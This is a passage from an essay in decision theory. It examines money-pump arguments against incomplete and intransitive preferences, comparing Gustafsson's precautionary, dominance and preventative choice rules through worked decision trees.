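| Node | Kay holds | Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
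| 1 | A | B | on to node 2 | ends with A |
| 2 | B | A⁻ | ends with A⁻ | ends with B |

At node 2 she prefers neither A⁻ to B nor B to A⁻, so her preferences give her no reason to call either choice irrational. The holiday was available for a dollar less at node 1, but that option is gone. By Decision-Tree Separability, only the options she can still reach matter.

At node 1 she therefore can't rule out either A⁻ or B as the result of accepting. She doesn't prefer the holiday she has to B, so it may seem that accepting is not irrational either. But if neither choice is irrational, Kay can make both and end up paying a dollar for a holiday she had already booked. This violates the Principle of Unexploitability, since she could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

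Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that accepting the first trade must be rationally permissible. Gustafsson replies that Peterson assumes myopic choice. A myopic Kay would compare only the holiday with the course, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse that exchange. With foresight, she can see that accepting leads to a second choice, which may leave her with a soured holiday. Comparing only the holiday with the course doesn't settle whether that risk is acceptable.

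The reply defeats Peterson's argument without showing that his conclusion is wrong. Gustafsson goes on to argue that the first choice is the one at fault, but he needs several further principles to do so.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson sorts money pumps by whether rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter or only permits it, building on a distinction that he and Nicolas Espinoza drew in 2010. Kay is only permitted to make the choices that lose her a dollar to the travel agent, while the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump is required to pay.

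| Type of pump | Rational status of going along |
|---|---|
| Forcing | required at every step |
| Permitting | permitted at every step |
| Non-prohibiting | prohibited at no step |
| Non-forcing | prohibited at no step, and not required at some step |

Peterson thinks that a person with a preferential gap between two options may rationally choose either. Gustafsson distinguishes "permitted" from "not prohibited", and thinks that neither choice is permitted but neither is irrational. He defines an action as irrational only if it is not permitted and not doing it is permitted. When there is a gap, choosing one option is not irrational, because choosing the other is not permitted. The money-pump argument does not depend on this disagreement, because on both views Kay is not irrational to choose either A⁻ or B at node 2.

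If accepting at node 1 isn't irrational, the Single-Souring Money Pump is non-forcing, so it is a poor scheme for the travel agent. He wants Kay's dollar without giving anything up. But Kay might accept the course and refuse to exchange it back. He would then have traded the course for the holiday, which need not be in his interest and isn't contrary to hers.

Suppose the course is worth $20 more to him than the holiday. If nine out of ten customers like Kay come back and one keeps the course, he takes $9 from the nine and loses $20 on the tenth. He could do better with a course that is worth less to him than the holiday, but then he would just be making an ordinary trading profit. John Cantwell's three-branch pump against cyclic preferences has a similar defect.

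The argument against Kay's preferences faces a more serious problem. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only to preferences that force an agent into irrationality, and Kay's don't force her to do anything at node 2. She can keep her preferences, meet the travel agent, and come away with A or B. Rationality may also have further requirements that would keep her from losing the dollar without conflicting with her preferences. Gustafsson grants that non-forcing pumps are open to this reply, but he thinks that further assumptions about how the agent chooses can sometimes block it.

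A gap can even disrupt a pump designed for a different defect. Suppose the coffee drinker still prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between C and A instead of preferring C to A. At node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, they might then take C or keep A. Refusing B at node 2 could therefore lead to A, which they prefer to B, or to C, which they like less than B. The simple method no longer settles what they would do at node 2, or whether they should pay at node 1.

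Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. His example is a person choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, who does not want to judge either to be at least as preferred as the other. One can take this person's preferences to be incomplete, or one can hold that one career is at least as preferred as the other but that it is indeterminate which. Gustafsson argued that the case for transitivity works on the second reading. In 2022 he first defended Completeness and then relied on it to argue for transitivity.

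### Carrying a set back through the tree

The formal literature on decision trees has a well-developed method for passing sets backward. Huntley and Troffaes start from a choice function, which takes any set of options and returns those the agent does not reject. For example, Kay might reject an option if and only if she strictly prefers another option in the set.

The agent begins at the end of the tree, applies the choice function there, and keeps every plan it selects. At an earlier choice node, they pool the plans kept from all the branches and apply the choice function again. At a chance node, they combine the plans kept for each possible event and apply the function again. At the start of the tree, they are left with a set of acceptable plans.

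The alternative is to list all the plans at the start and apply the choice function once. This quickly becomes impractical, since a tree in which every path contains ten choices has at least 1,024 plans.

The walker from the waterproof example can use the method if they can also buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. They then have six plans, two of which are to skip the paper and either take the waterproof or leave it. The other four are to buy the paper and respond to its two possible forecasts in one of four ways. On every probability the walker considers possible, taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain and leaving it is better after a dry forecast. This rules out all but one of the newspaper plans, so the walker has only three plans to compare at the start.

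In Huntley and Troffaes's calculation, the walker should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 units. If it costs more than 1.58, the walker should not buy it but still has no preference about the waterproof. Between those prices, all three plans are acceptable. Exact probabilities would give a single cut-off at 1.2. Comparing all six plans at once gives the same answers.

The two methods always agree in trees without chance events if the choice function is path independent. This means that the agent can split a set of options into groups, reject some from each group, and then choose among those left, without affecting the final result. Kay's rule is path independent because if she rejects an option when another in its group is better, that better option, or one better still, will be among those left.

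Chance events bring in further conditions. The main one is that an agent who rejects an option at a later node must also reject any plan that relies on it, even if chance might keep them from reaching that node. Huntley and Troffaes prove that two well-known rules for imprecise probabilities, neither of which requires a complete ranking, meet all the conditions. Maximality rejects an option if another has a higher expected value on every probability distribution the agent considers possible. E-admissibility keeps an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one of those distributions.

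### Where the plan and the later node part

A person who picks a whole plan at the start can still reject an option that she would allow if she considered only a later node. Huntley and Troffaes illustrate this with a small tree that has the same shape as the Single-Souring Money Pump. In Kay's version, the three possible results are A, A⁻ and B. At node 1 she chooses among all three and rejects A⁻ because she prefers A. That leaves A and B, so any acceptable plan that reaches node 2 ends with B. But at node 2 she has only A⁻ and B, and she rejects neither.

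| How Kay chooses | What she keeps | What this allows at node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All plans at once, from node 1 | A, B | B |
| Carrying sets back to node 1 | A, B | B |
| Looking at node 2 by itself | A⁻, B | A⁻ or B |

The first two methods agree with each other but not with what Kay would allow on reaching node 2. There she would allow every choice included in an acceptable plan, plus one that is in none of them. If she sets out to get the course and then pays a dollar to have the holiday back, Kikuti and colleagues would call this inconsistent choice, which means selecting a plan and later departing from it.

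Huntley and Troffaes call exact agreement "subtree perfectness". It holds when the acceptable plans for the whole tree allow, at each later node, exactly the choices the agent would accept there anyway. They prove that an agent who chooses among whole plans can have subtree perfectness in every tree only if the agent's choices fit a complete and transitive ranking. Peter Hammond had already reached a very similar result from closely related assumptions.

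This looks like an argument for Completeness that needs no exploiter, but a defender of gaps can reply that Kay rejects A⁻ at node 1 because A is available, and at node 2 it isn't. It is not obvious why she should reach the same verdict at both nodes. Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and think one should hesitate before giving it up, though they do not claim that rationality requires it.

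A complete ranking doesn't guarantee that later choices will match the best overall plan, either. The Γ-maximin rule ranks options by their lowest expected value across the probabilities a person considers possible. Kikuti and colleagues adapt an example from Seidenfeld in which someone following this rule discards actions at later nodes that the best overall plan includes.

A simpler tree shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, and someone tosses a fair coin. After heads, the agent can have 0.4 units for certain or a bet that pays 1 if it rains. After tails, they can have 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Either bet may be worth as little as 0.25 at that point, so they take the 0.4 at both nodes. Before the toss, though, a plan to bet at both nodes has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, because the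 two bets hedge each other. Reasoning node by node therefore rules out the better plan. This doesn't happen in Kay's tree, because carrying sets back to node 1 never discards an acceptable plan.

Kay can't rule out A⁻ simply by settling on A or B at node 1, unless she can also make sure that she sticks to her plan. The set-based method leaves out this condition when it treats {A⁻, B} as a menu from which she can choose at node 1. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that only the agent's own resolution keeps them to a plan, so one could accept such a solution only for someone who gets no chance to reconsider, for instance because they have instructed others to carry it out.

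A sophisticated agent has to treat the set {A⁻, B} as a list of things that might happen. Seidenfeld has proposed that the agent regard a node with several acceptable options as a chance event about which she is completely ignorant. On this approach, Kay reaches no verdict at node 2 that clashes with an earlier plan, because she never chooses among whole plans. At node 1 she compares the holiday she has with a gamble that will give her either a soured holiday or the course, and she assigns no probabilities to the two outcomes.

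## The precautionary, dominance and preventative rules

Kay needs a rule for comparing sets of possible outcomes before she can decide whether to give up the holiday she has booked. Gustafsson states three such rules in different parts of his book and uses them for different purposes.

### What an option can lead to

All three rules use Gustafsson's notion of a rationally allowed outcome of an option X, which is the prospect of an available plan that starts with X and continues with choices that are not irrational. Let R(X) be the set of these outcomes. If X ends the series, R(X) contains only the prospect the agent then holds. In the travel agent's tree, R(refuse) is {A} and R(accept) is {A⁻, B}.

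Gustafsson defines allowed outcomes by what is "not irrational". On his view, a gap leaves neither choice positively permitted, so if he had defined them by what is permitted, accepting the travel agent's offer would have no allowed outcomes for Kay to compare.

In a finite tree, the agent can apply the rules by working backward from the final choices. At a final choice, choosing an option is irrational if the agent strictly prefers the other. This determines the allowed outcomes one step earlier, where the agent can apply a rule, and so on back to the start. Working backward avoids circularity, even though the rules use allowed outcomes to identify irrational choices and allowed outcomes depend on which choices are irrational.

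### The three rules

In the table, x stands for an allowed outcome of X and y for an allowed outcome of Y. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Rule | Choosing X over Y is irrational if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | X may end worse than Y, and Y cannot end worse than X | ∃x ∃y (y ≻ x), and there are no x and y such that x ≻ y |
| Dominance | X may end worse than Y, and every allowed outcome of Y is at least as preferred as every one of X | ∃x ∃y (y ≻ x), and ∀x ∀y (y ≿ x) |
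| Preventative | some allowed outcome of X is less preferred than every allowed outcome of Y | ∃x ∀y (y ≻ x) |

"X may end worse than Y" means that the agent prefers at least one allowed outcome of Y to at least one allowed outcome of X. It does not mean that X has the worst outcome overall, since there might not be a worst outcome if the agent can't rank all the outcomes.

The preventative rule is ambiguous. Gustafsson writes "less preferred than any rationally allowed outcome of Y", and "any" can mean "some" or "every". His own use of the rule fits both readings, because Y has only one allowed outcome there. "Every" is the better reading, because he writes "some" when he means "some" in the other two rules, and because a version with "some" would have absurd results. Suppose Kay must choose between a node that offers A or B⁻ and a node that offers B or A⁻. B⁻ in the first node is worse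 than B in the second, and A⁻ in the second is worse than A in the first, so the "some" version would forbid choosing either node.

When the preventative rule is stated with "every", it can't forbid both of two options, X and Y. Forbidding both would require an outcome of X that is less preferred than every outcome of Y, and an outcome of Y that is less preferred than every outcome of X. Each of these two outcomes would then be less preferred than the other, which is impossible. The precautionary and dominance rules can't forbid both options either, since each forbids X only if Y can't end worse than X.

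Gustafsson gives each rule as a sufficient condition for irrationality, so an agent could follow more than one. The precautionary and preventative rules never conflict by forbidding opposite choices between two sets of outcomes, X and Y. If the precautionary rule forbids X, no outcome in Y is worse than any outcome in X, but the preventative rule forbids Y only if some outcome in Y is worse than some outcome in X. To isolate the effect of each rule, the discussion from here on is of an agent who uses only one of them and for whom nothing else makes a choice irrational.

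The three rules can differ only when at least one option leads to a further choice. When both options end the series, each rule forbids an option only if the agent strictly prefers the other.

### Why Completeness removes the difference

The precautionary and dominance rules both require that X may end worse than Y, but they differ in how they rule out X ending better. The precautionary rule requires that the agent not strictly prefer any outcome of X to any outcome of Y, while the dominance rule requires that every outcome of Y be at least as preferred as every outcome of X.

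Given Completeness, these are equivalent. Take any outcome x of X and any outcome y of Y. The agent strictly prefers x to y if and only if x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x fails. Suppose the agent does not strictly prefer x to y. Then either y ≿ x holds or x ≿ y fails. If x ≿ y fails, Completeness implies y ≿ x, so y ≿ x holds in both cases. Conversely, if y ≿ x holds, then by definition the agent does not strictly prefer x to y.

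This shows that the two rules forbid the same choices whenever the sets of allowed outcomes are the same. In a finite tree, both rules forbid the same choices at the last nodes, so the choices one step earlier lead to the same sets of allowed outcomes under both. The rules therefore forbid the same choices there too. Repeating this reasoning back to the first node shows that they forbid the same choices throughout the tree.

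Without Completeness, the proof fails when there is a gap between x and y. The agent then does not strictly prefer x, so the pair doesn't stop the precautionary rule from forbidding X. But y isn't at least as preferred as x either, so a single such gap stops the dominance rule from forbidding X. Given the same allowed outcomes, the precautionary rule therefore forbids everything the dominance rule forbids, and sometimes more.

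If the agent's preferences are transitive as well as complete, the preventative rule agrees with the other two, at least in finite trees without chance events. Such an agent is indifferent between all the outcomes they might rationally reach from a given node, because they would never pick a less preferred one. Each option therefore has a single value for them, and all three rules forbid the option with the lower value, so the agent doesn't have to decide which rule to use.

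### Four small trees

Kay does have to decide. Her scores are still (10, 2) for the holiday A and (2, 10) for the course B. Each dollar adds 1 to both scores, so the holiday with an extra dollar, A⁺, is (11, 3). She has a gap between every version of the holiday here and every version of the course.

In each tree below, Kay can stop immediately with a certain prospect or move on. The verdicts are worked out here from the definitions and her scores. Gustafsson discusses tree (a) in defending precaution, but the verdicts are not taken from him.

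| Tree | If she stops | If she moves on | Precautionary | Dominance | Preventative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A | choice of A⁻ or B | forbids moving on | forbids neither | forbids moving on |
| (b) | A | choice of A⁺ or B | forbids stopping | forbids neither | forbids neither |
| (c) | A⁻ | choice of A or B | forbids stopping | forbids neither | forbids neither |
| (d) | A | choice between two nodes, one with A⁻ or B, the other with A⁺ or B⁻ | forbids neither | forbids neither | forbids moving on |

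Tree (a) is the travel agent's scheme, the Single-Souring Money Pump. Moving on may leave Kay with A⁻, which is worse than A, and can't leave her with anything she prefers to A, so the precautionary rule applies. The preventative rule also applies, because A is the only outcome of stopping and A⁻ is worse than A. The dominance rule doesn't apply, because it requires A to be at least as preferred as the course, and it isn't. An agent who used only the dominance rule could accept both trades and lose the dollar.

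In tree (b), Kay can keep her holiday (A) or move on to a choice between the same holiday with a dollar refunded (A⁺) and the course (B). Stopping may end worse than moving on, since A is worse than A⁺, and moving on can't end worse than stopping. The precautionary rule therefore requires her to move on. Its name is a little misleading here, because the rule requires her to take an opportunity as well as avoid a danger. The preventative rule would forbid stopping only if A were worse than both A⁺ and B, and A isn't worse than B because there is a preferential gap between them. The same gap keeps the dominance rule from forbidding stopping.

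Tree (c) is the same tree with every version of the holiday a dollar worse, so the verdicts have to be the same, but it shows more clearly what the weaker rules allow. Suppose Kay has booked the holiday, and the travel agent asks for a dollar to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the course in exchange for the holiday, and she can turn that down too. Precaution forbids paying, because A⁻ is worse than A and neither A nor B is worse than A⁻. The other two rules don't forbid it, so if Kay used either one alone, she could pay a dollar to avoid an offer that she could have turned down for free.

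If Kay moves on in tree (d), she must choose between the node with A⁻ or B and the node with A⁺ or B⁻. Either node may end worse than the other, because A⁻ is worse than A⁺ and B⁻ is worse than B. Precaution therefore forbids neither node, and neither does dominance. The preventative rule doesn't help, since neither A⁻ nor B⁻ is worse than the other. So all four outcomes are allowed if she moves on.

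At the start, the precautionary rule forbids neither option, because moving on might leave Kay either worse off or better off than A. The preventative rule forbids moving on regardless of the possible gain, because moving on could lead to A⁻, which is worse than A, the only possible outcome of stopping.

So precaution doesn't protect Kay from every needless loss. In tree (d) she could follow it and still end up with A⁻ when she could have kept A. The travel agent would be taking a considerable risk with this scheme, since Kay might equally well leave with the extra dollar. Someone who followed both precaution and the preventative rule would avoid the loss in all four trees. But that combination is quite conservative, since in tree (d) it makes Kay pass up the chance of A⁺ even though she will make every later choice herself.

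The dominance rule forbids nothing in these trees because moving on can always lead to the course, and Kay can't rank the course against any version of the holiday. The rule can still apply to agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose Kay has won both the holiday and the course, with scores of (12, 12), and someone invites her to give them up for a choice of one. All three rules forbid her to agree because she prefers having both to having either one, even though she can't say which she would take.

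### Ties instead of gaps

Gustafsson introduces the dominance rule after arguing for Completeness, when he turns to agents whose preferences are complete but not transitive. These agents are indifferent between options in the cases where Kay has a preferential gap.

His example is a coffee drinker who has the same palate as before and cares only about taste. The drinker is therefore indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. To fit the usual letters, let A be three lumps, B one and C two, so A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A.

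In the Upfront Money Pump, this drinker is asked for a payment, then offered B and then C, and the offers stop as soon as they accept. At the last node they are indifferent between taking C and keeping A, so they might do either. At node 2 they therefore compare B with A and C. A is better than B, and C is as good as B, so the dominance rule forbids taking B. At node 1 they compare A⁻ with A and C. A is better than A⁻, and Gustafsson finds it plausible that C is at least as preferred as A⁻, since C tied with A before the payment. The rule therefore forbids paying, and the drinker ends up with two or three lumps for free.

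A drinker who used only the preventative rule would pay at node 1. At node 2, that rule doesn't forbid B, because B is not worse than C. It doesn't forbid refusing B either, so B, C and A are all allowed outcomes of refusing to pay at node 1. But B is worse than A⁻, the only outcome of paying, so the preventative rule forbids refusing to pay. The drinker's preferences are complete, so Completeness alone doesn't make the preventative rule agree with the other two.

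Since the dominance rule blocks the simple pump, Gustafsson needs another argument against these preferences. One of his arguments assumes that souring one of two tied options breaks the tie. The drinker would then prefer one lump to a slightly soured two lumps. If the sourings are the right size, the drinker would also prefer the soured two lumps to a slightly soured three lumps, and would still prefer the soured three lumps to one lump. The Upfront Money Pump works against this cycle of strict preferences.

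Gustafsson admits that the assumption needs defending, because it is a special case of the transitivity he wants to establish. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that a tie that remains after such a change behaves just like a gap, and that a version of his pump against gaps would work against it.

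### The Strict-Preference Money Pump

He can assume less with a different pattern of preferences. Suppose the drinker who is trying to eat less sugar prefers one lump to two, and two to three, but is indifferent between one and three because the sweeter taste of three lumps exactly makes up for the extra sugar. With the original labels, A for one lump, B for two and C for three, the preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Strict preference is no longer transitive, since the drinker prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.

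The Upfront Money Pump does not work against this drinker under the dominance rule. At the last node, they might take C or keep A. Refusing B at node 2 could therefore lead to something worse than B or something better, so the rule permits both accepting and refusing B. The exploiter needs a way to stop the drinker from reaching the last node.

Gustafsson solves this by adding an offer, C⁺, which is three lumps with a small bonus. He calls the result the Strict-Preference Money Pump. The drinker starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

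| Node | Offer | What refusing can lead to | Drinker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | B | accepts |
| 2 | B | C⁺ | accepts |
| 3 | C⁺ | C or A | accepts |
| 4 | C | A | either |

The exploiter chooses the payment and the bonus so that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B and B ≻ C⁺ ≻ C. Both are possible if every strict preference survives some small loss to the better option and some small improvement to the worse one.

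At node 4 the drinker is indifferent, so R(refuse) at node 3 is {C, A}. C⁺ is better than C, but for the dominance rule to apply, C⁺ must also be at least as preferred as A. Gustafsson derives this from Completeness and the modest assumption that adding a bonus to one of two tied options does not make it less preferred than the other. The assumption implies that the drinker doesn't prefer A to C⁺, so by Completeness C⁺ ≿ A. The dominance rule therefore forbids refusing, and the drinker would take C⁺ at node 3.

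Only one option is permissible at each remaining node. At node 2 the drinker chooses B over C⁺. At node 1 they choose A⁻ over B, so they pay. They could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

This pump is BI-terminating, so the weaker assumption about trusting oneself is enough. It also requires only that a small bonus not tip the preference the wrong way, not that the bonus break a tie, so it is less open than the souring argument to the charge of circularity.

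The pump doesn't work against the drinker who cares only about taste. They are indifferent between B and C, and may well prefer C⁺ to B. If so, they would refuse B at node 2 to get C⁺, and would have no reason to pay at node 1.

Suppose the tie between A and C is a gap, and the drinker also has a gap between A and C⁺. The pump is then forcing under the precautionary rule but not under the dominance rule. Gustafsson doesn't need to consider this case, since he takes himself to have excluded gaps by this stage. Refusing C⁺ at node 3 may still lead to C, which is worse than C⁺, and can't lead to anything the drinker prefers to C⁺. Precaution therefore forbids refusing, and the drinker takes C⁺ at node 3, B at node 2 and A⁻ at node 1. The dominance rule no longer forbids refusing at node 3, because C⁺ is not at least as preferred as A. The drinker might then end up with A, so nothing forces them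 to pay.

### Endless series of better offers

The preventative rule comes from a different problem. Some object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems able to exploit anyone who prefers more money to less.

Gustafsson calls the example the Infinite Money Pump. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers a trade to A⁺, which adds some money, then to A⁺⁺, which adds more, and so on without end. Each trade looks like an improvement, and the agent can stop at any point and keep the money received so far. But an agent who accepts every offer has to give it all back and make a further payment, which leaves them with A⁻, an outcome worse than A.

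Ordinary backward induction has no last node to start from, but it can still show that the agent isn't required to accept every offer. If they were, they would know at the first node that accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to A, so they would have to refuse, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer.

It is harder to show that accepting every offer isn't even allowed, and the argument for this uses the preventative rule. Suppose that no acceptance along the way is irrational. Then A⁻ is an allowed outcome of accepting the first offer. Since A⁻ is worse than A, the only outcome of refusing, the rule forbids accepting the first offer, which again contradicts the supposition. The precautionary and dominance rules wouldn't forbid accepting it if the agent might also stop later with a profit. Accepting would then have an allowed outcome better than A, and neither rule forbids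 a choice that might lead to a gain.

However, the rule doesn't determine where the agent should stop. Suppose it forbids accepting the hundredth offer because the agent might go on to accept all the later ones. The same reasoning would forbid accepting the hundred-and-first. But if the agent could not rationally accept the hundred-and-first offer, they could safely accept the hundredth, and the rule would have no reason to forbid it. The same argument applies to any other offer. The rule defines allowed outcomes by working back from the end of the tree, so it can't be expected to give complete answers when the tree has no end.

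Stopping at the first node of every such problem does not work either. In the Upfront Infinite Money Pump, the exploiter first asks for a payment to go away, slightly smaller than what an agent would pay by accepting all the later trades. An agent who always stops at the first node would make this payment.

Gustafsson only sketches an answer, suggesting that agents should consider possible rationales for their choices and discard any that they would no longer find compelling at a later node. A plan to stop after a million trades fails this test because a million is arbitrary, and an agent who got there would want another million. The rationale for walking away with A, by contrast, is to avoid paying for what one could keep for free. A randomising agent could instead refuse each offer with a tiny fixed probability, which guarantees that they stop eventually. But when the result of a draw is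 to stop, they may be tempted to draw again.

Whatever the agent does, they miss out on some money, because they could always have accepted one more offer before stopping. Because of cases like this, Gustafsson ties irrationality to exploitation rather than to missing a sure benefit.

### Avoiding hard choices

Under all three rules, a hard choice matters only because of the outcomes it may lead to, so none of them gives Kay a reason to avoid a choice merely because she would find it hard. If she can keep the holiday or move on to a free choice between the same holiday and the course, each rule allows her to do either.

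Some economists model people who would rather not face that choice. They study preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, suppose that a person has a strict preference between some pairs of options, can't rank other pairs, and doesn't expect this to change before the final choice. If such a person can't rank x and y, they prefer both the menu with only x and the menu with only y to the menu with both options.

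Arlegi and colleagues contrast this with models of temptation and regret. A dieter may prefer a menu with only salad to a menu with salad and cake, but would prefer the menu with both to one with only cake. When a person can't rank two options, a menu with either one alone is better than a menu with both. Their most extreme example is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, who has to decide which of her two children will live and would surely have preferred not to have the choice.

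The aversion can be intrinsic or instrumental. If it is intrinsic, a new option makes a menu worse when the person can't rank it against some option already there. If it is instrumental, a new option makes the menu worse only when the person can't rank it against any of the best options there and nothing on the menu is better than it. For example, a vegetarian with the instrumental form who can't rank chicken and turkey doesn't mind seeing both on a menu that includes a vegetarian meal, but is bothered by a second vegetarian meal that they can't rank against the first.

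These attitudes can lead to the opposite of what precaution requires. In tree (c), Kay can either pay a dollar to keep the holiday or face a free choice between the holiday and the course. Precaution forbids paying, but someone who dislikes hard choices enough might gladly pay. The conditions that Arlegi and colleagues set out don't determine whether such a person would pay, because they compare only menus that differ by one option.

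The conflict disappears if the strain of choosing is part of the outcome, as it should be if outcomes cover everything the agent cares about. Suppose that facing the choice would be as bad for Kay as losing three dollars. Refusing to pay would then lead to a holiday scored at (7, −1) or a course scored at (−1, 7), while paying leads to a holiday scored at (9, 1). The holiday she would get by paying is better than the strained holiday, and there is a gap between it and the strained course. This matches tree (a), so precaution now requires her to pay. She is paying for a holiday without the strain, which she could not have had for free.

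Other economists draw the opposite conclusion from indecision. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies an agent who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecision makes this agent value larger menus.

Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, links the two attitudes more tightly. His agent can't rank sunscreen and an umbrella because they don't yet know which they will need. Koida assumes that adding an option makes a menu strictly better if and only if nothing the agent can already get from the menu, including by randomising, is at least as preferred as the new option. For example, Kay would gain nothing by adding an option that scores (5, 5) to a menu of A and B. She can't rank it against either of them, but tossing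 a coin between them gives (6, 6). Koida proves that, given this assumption and some standard ones, the points of view that make the agent indecisive now are exactly the tastes they think they may have later.

This gives a different verdict on the travel agent's scheme. Suppose Kay expects to find out before node 2 whether she cares about her options as a parent or as a painter, and gives the two equal weight. Keeping the holiday is worth 10 to the parent and 2 to the painter, a total of 12. If she accepts the first trade, she can take the soured holiday, worth 9, if she turns out to be a parent, or the course, worth 10, if she turns out to be a painter. That totals 19, so she should accept. Precaution forbids accepting in tree (a) only because her gap will remain when she has to choose, and she will have learned nothing to guide her.

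## The argument that precaution is rationally required

Suppose Kay accepts both of the travel agent's trades and ends up with A⁻ when she could have kept A. If this was irrational, then either she made a mistake when she gave up the holiday, or she made one when she paid to get it back, or each choice was rational on its own and only the two together were irrational.

Gustafsson argues that Kay's mistake was giving up the holiday. If he is right, a rational Kay would refuse the first trade and the travel agent would get nothing. But the same reasoning requires her to be cautious in other decision trees, where a cleverer opponent can use this caution to exploit her.

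### Regret and sunk costs

By the time Kay has A⁻, she has turned down the original holiday at node 1 and the course at node 2. Of these, she prefers only the holiday to A⁻, so Gustafsson thinks she should regret giving up the holiday. This seems right, but it identifies her mistake only if we assume she made one.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1987 that people avoid money pumps if they never pay for something when they would regret having turned it down for free. Gustafsson replies that this regret is about the earlier refusal. At node 2 Kay knows she won't regret the choice she is about to make, so the prospect of regret gives her no reason to keep the course.

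One could still fault the choice at node 2 by appealing to forward induction, which means deliberating on the assumption that one's earlier choices were rational. At node 2, Kay would assume that it was rational to give up A. If she now took A⁻, she would in effect have swapped A for A⁻, which isn't rational. So for her earlier choice to have been rational, she has to keep the course.

Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see why Kay should care at node 2 whether her earlier choice was rational. She can no longer have A, so its loss is a sunk cost, and her decision should depend only on how she compares the options she still has.

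Forward induction makes more sense in game theory, where it is usually used and where players apply it to each other. If your opponent's last move was rational, you may be able to infer from it what they plan to do next. In principle, you could predict your own future choices from your past ones in the same way. But Kay makes no choices after node 2, so she has none to predict. She would also be assuming that giving up the holiday was rational, which is the point in dispute.

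The sunk-cost reply depends on Decision-Tree Separability. Some defenders of resolute choice reject this principle, as does *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book. Gustafsson keeps it as a premise in a more formal argument.

### The derivation

The conclusion of that argument is a requirement called Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It tells an agent to choose X at a node *n* if all of these conditions hold:

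- X⁻ is a souring of X.
- The agent prefers X to X⁻.
- The agent does not prefer Y to X⁻.
- Node *n* is a choice between X and moving on to another node, *n\**.
- Node *n\** is a choice between X⁻ and Y.
- The agent knows at *n* what decision problem they face.

In the travel agent's tree, X is the holiday and Y is the course. The third condition ensures that moving on carries some danger. If Kay preferred the course to the soured holiday, she would keep the course at node 2. The requirement is minimal because it covers only trees with this shape, but it is strict within them because it applies however small the souring is.

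Gustafsson derives it from Decision-Tree Separability and three other premises:

- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** If an agent prefers X to X⁻ and knows that they face a tree of this shape, then moving on and choosing X⁻ is a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality.
- **The Principle of Rational Decomposition.** If an agent's credences (degrees of belief) and preferences are not irrational, and the agent makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
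- **The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.** The rational status of an option at a node, and of the agent's credences and preferences there, does not depend on what the agent would in fact choose at later nodes.

The derivation is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that Kay gives up A without violating any requirement of rationality.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kay's credences and preferences are not irrational. | Supposition |
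| 2 | They would not be irrational if she were to choose A⁻ at node 2. | Step 1 and Future-Choice Independence |
| 3 | If she were to choose A⁻, her sequence of choices would be irrational. | Irrationality of Single Sourings |
| 4 | If she were to choose A⁻, at least one of her two choices would be irrational. | Steps 2 and 3 and Rational Decomposition |
| 5 | Choosing A⁻ at node 2 would not be irrational. | Decision-Tree Separability |
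| 6 | If she were to choose A⁻, giving up A would be irrational. | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Giving up A is irrational whatever she chooses at node 2. | Step 6 and Future-Choice Independence |

Step 7 contradicts the supposition, so Kay can't give up A without violating a requirement of rationality. Nothing in the proof is specific to holidays or painting, so it works for anyone who meets the six conditions.

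Step 2 also assumes that Kay would have had the same beliefs and preferences before node 2 if she had chosen differently there. Gustafsson adopts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea that some quantum-level facts about the past might have been different if a person had acted otherwise. But he holds fixed every past fact that an outside instrument could in principle detect without significantly disturbing anything, and he counts beliefs and preferences among these.

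Decision-Tree Separability alone doesn't establish step 5. It implies only that whether choosing A⁻ at node 2 is rational doesn't depend on Kay having had A. Step 5 also needs the premise that it isn't irrational to choose A⁻ over B when she doesn't prefer B.

The steps don't depend on what Kay expects to do at node 2, so they apply even if she is certain she would keep the course.

### How much the Irrationality of Single Sourings claims

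Gustafsson can't simply use the Principle of Unexploitability in step 3, because it applies only if the agent would have got X by walking away from an exploiter's offers. This condition holds for Kay, who would have got A by walking away, but Gustafsson wants a requirement that also covers trees in which X is one of the things on offer.

It would go too far to say that it is always irrational to end up with X⁻ when some available plan led to X. A tree that Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump shows why. Kay first chooses between two nodes. One offers A⁻ or B, and the other offers A or B⁻. If she takes A⁻ at the first node, she could have had A at the second, and if she takes B⁻ at the second, she could have had B at the first.

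Suppose both of these sequences were irrational. By the reasoning in steps 4 to 7, it would then be irrational to go to either the first node or the second. Kay would have no rational way to start, and this alone would show that her preferences are irrational. But Gustafsson claims only that the tree is not a plausible exploitation scheme, because the exploiter might just end up trading B for some version of A.

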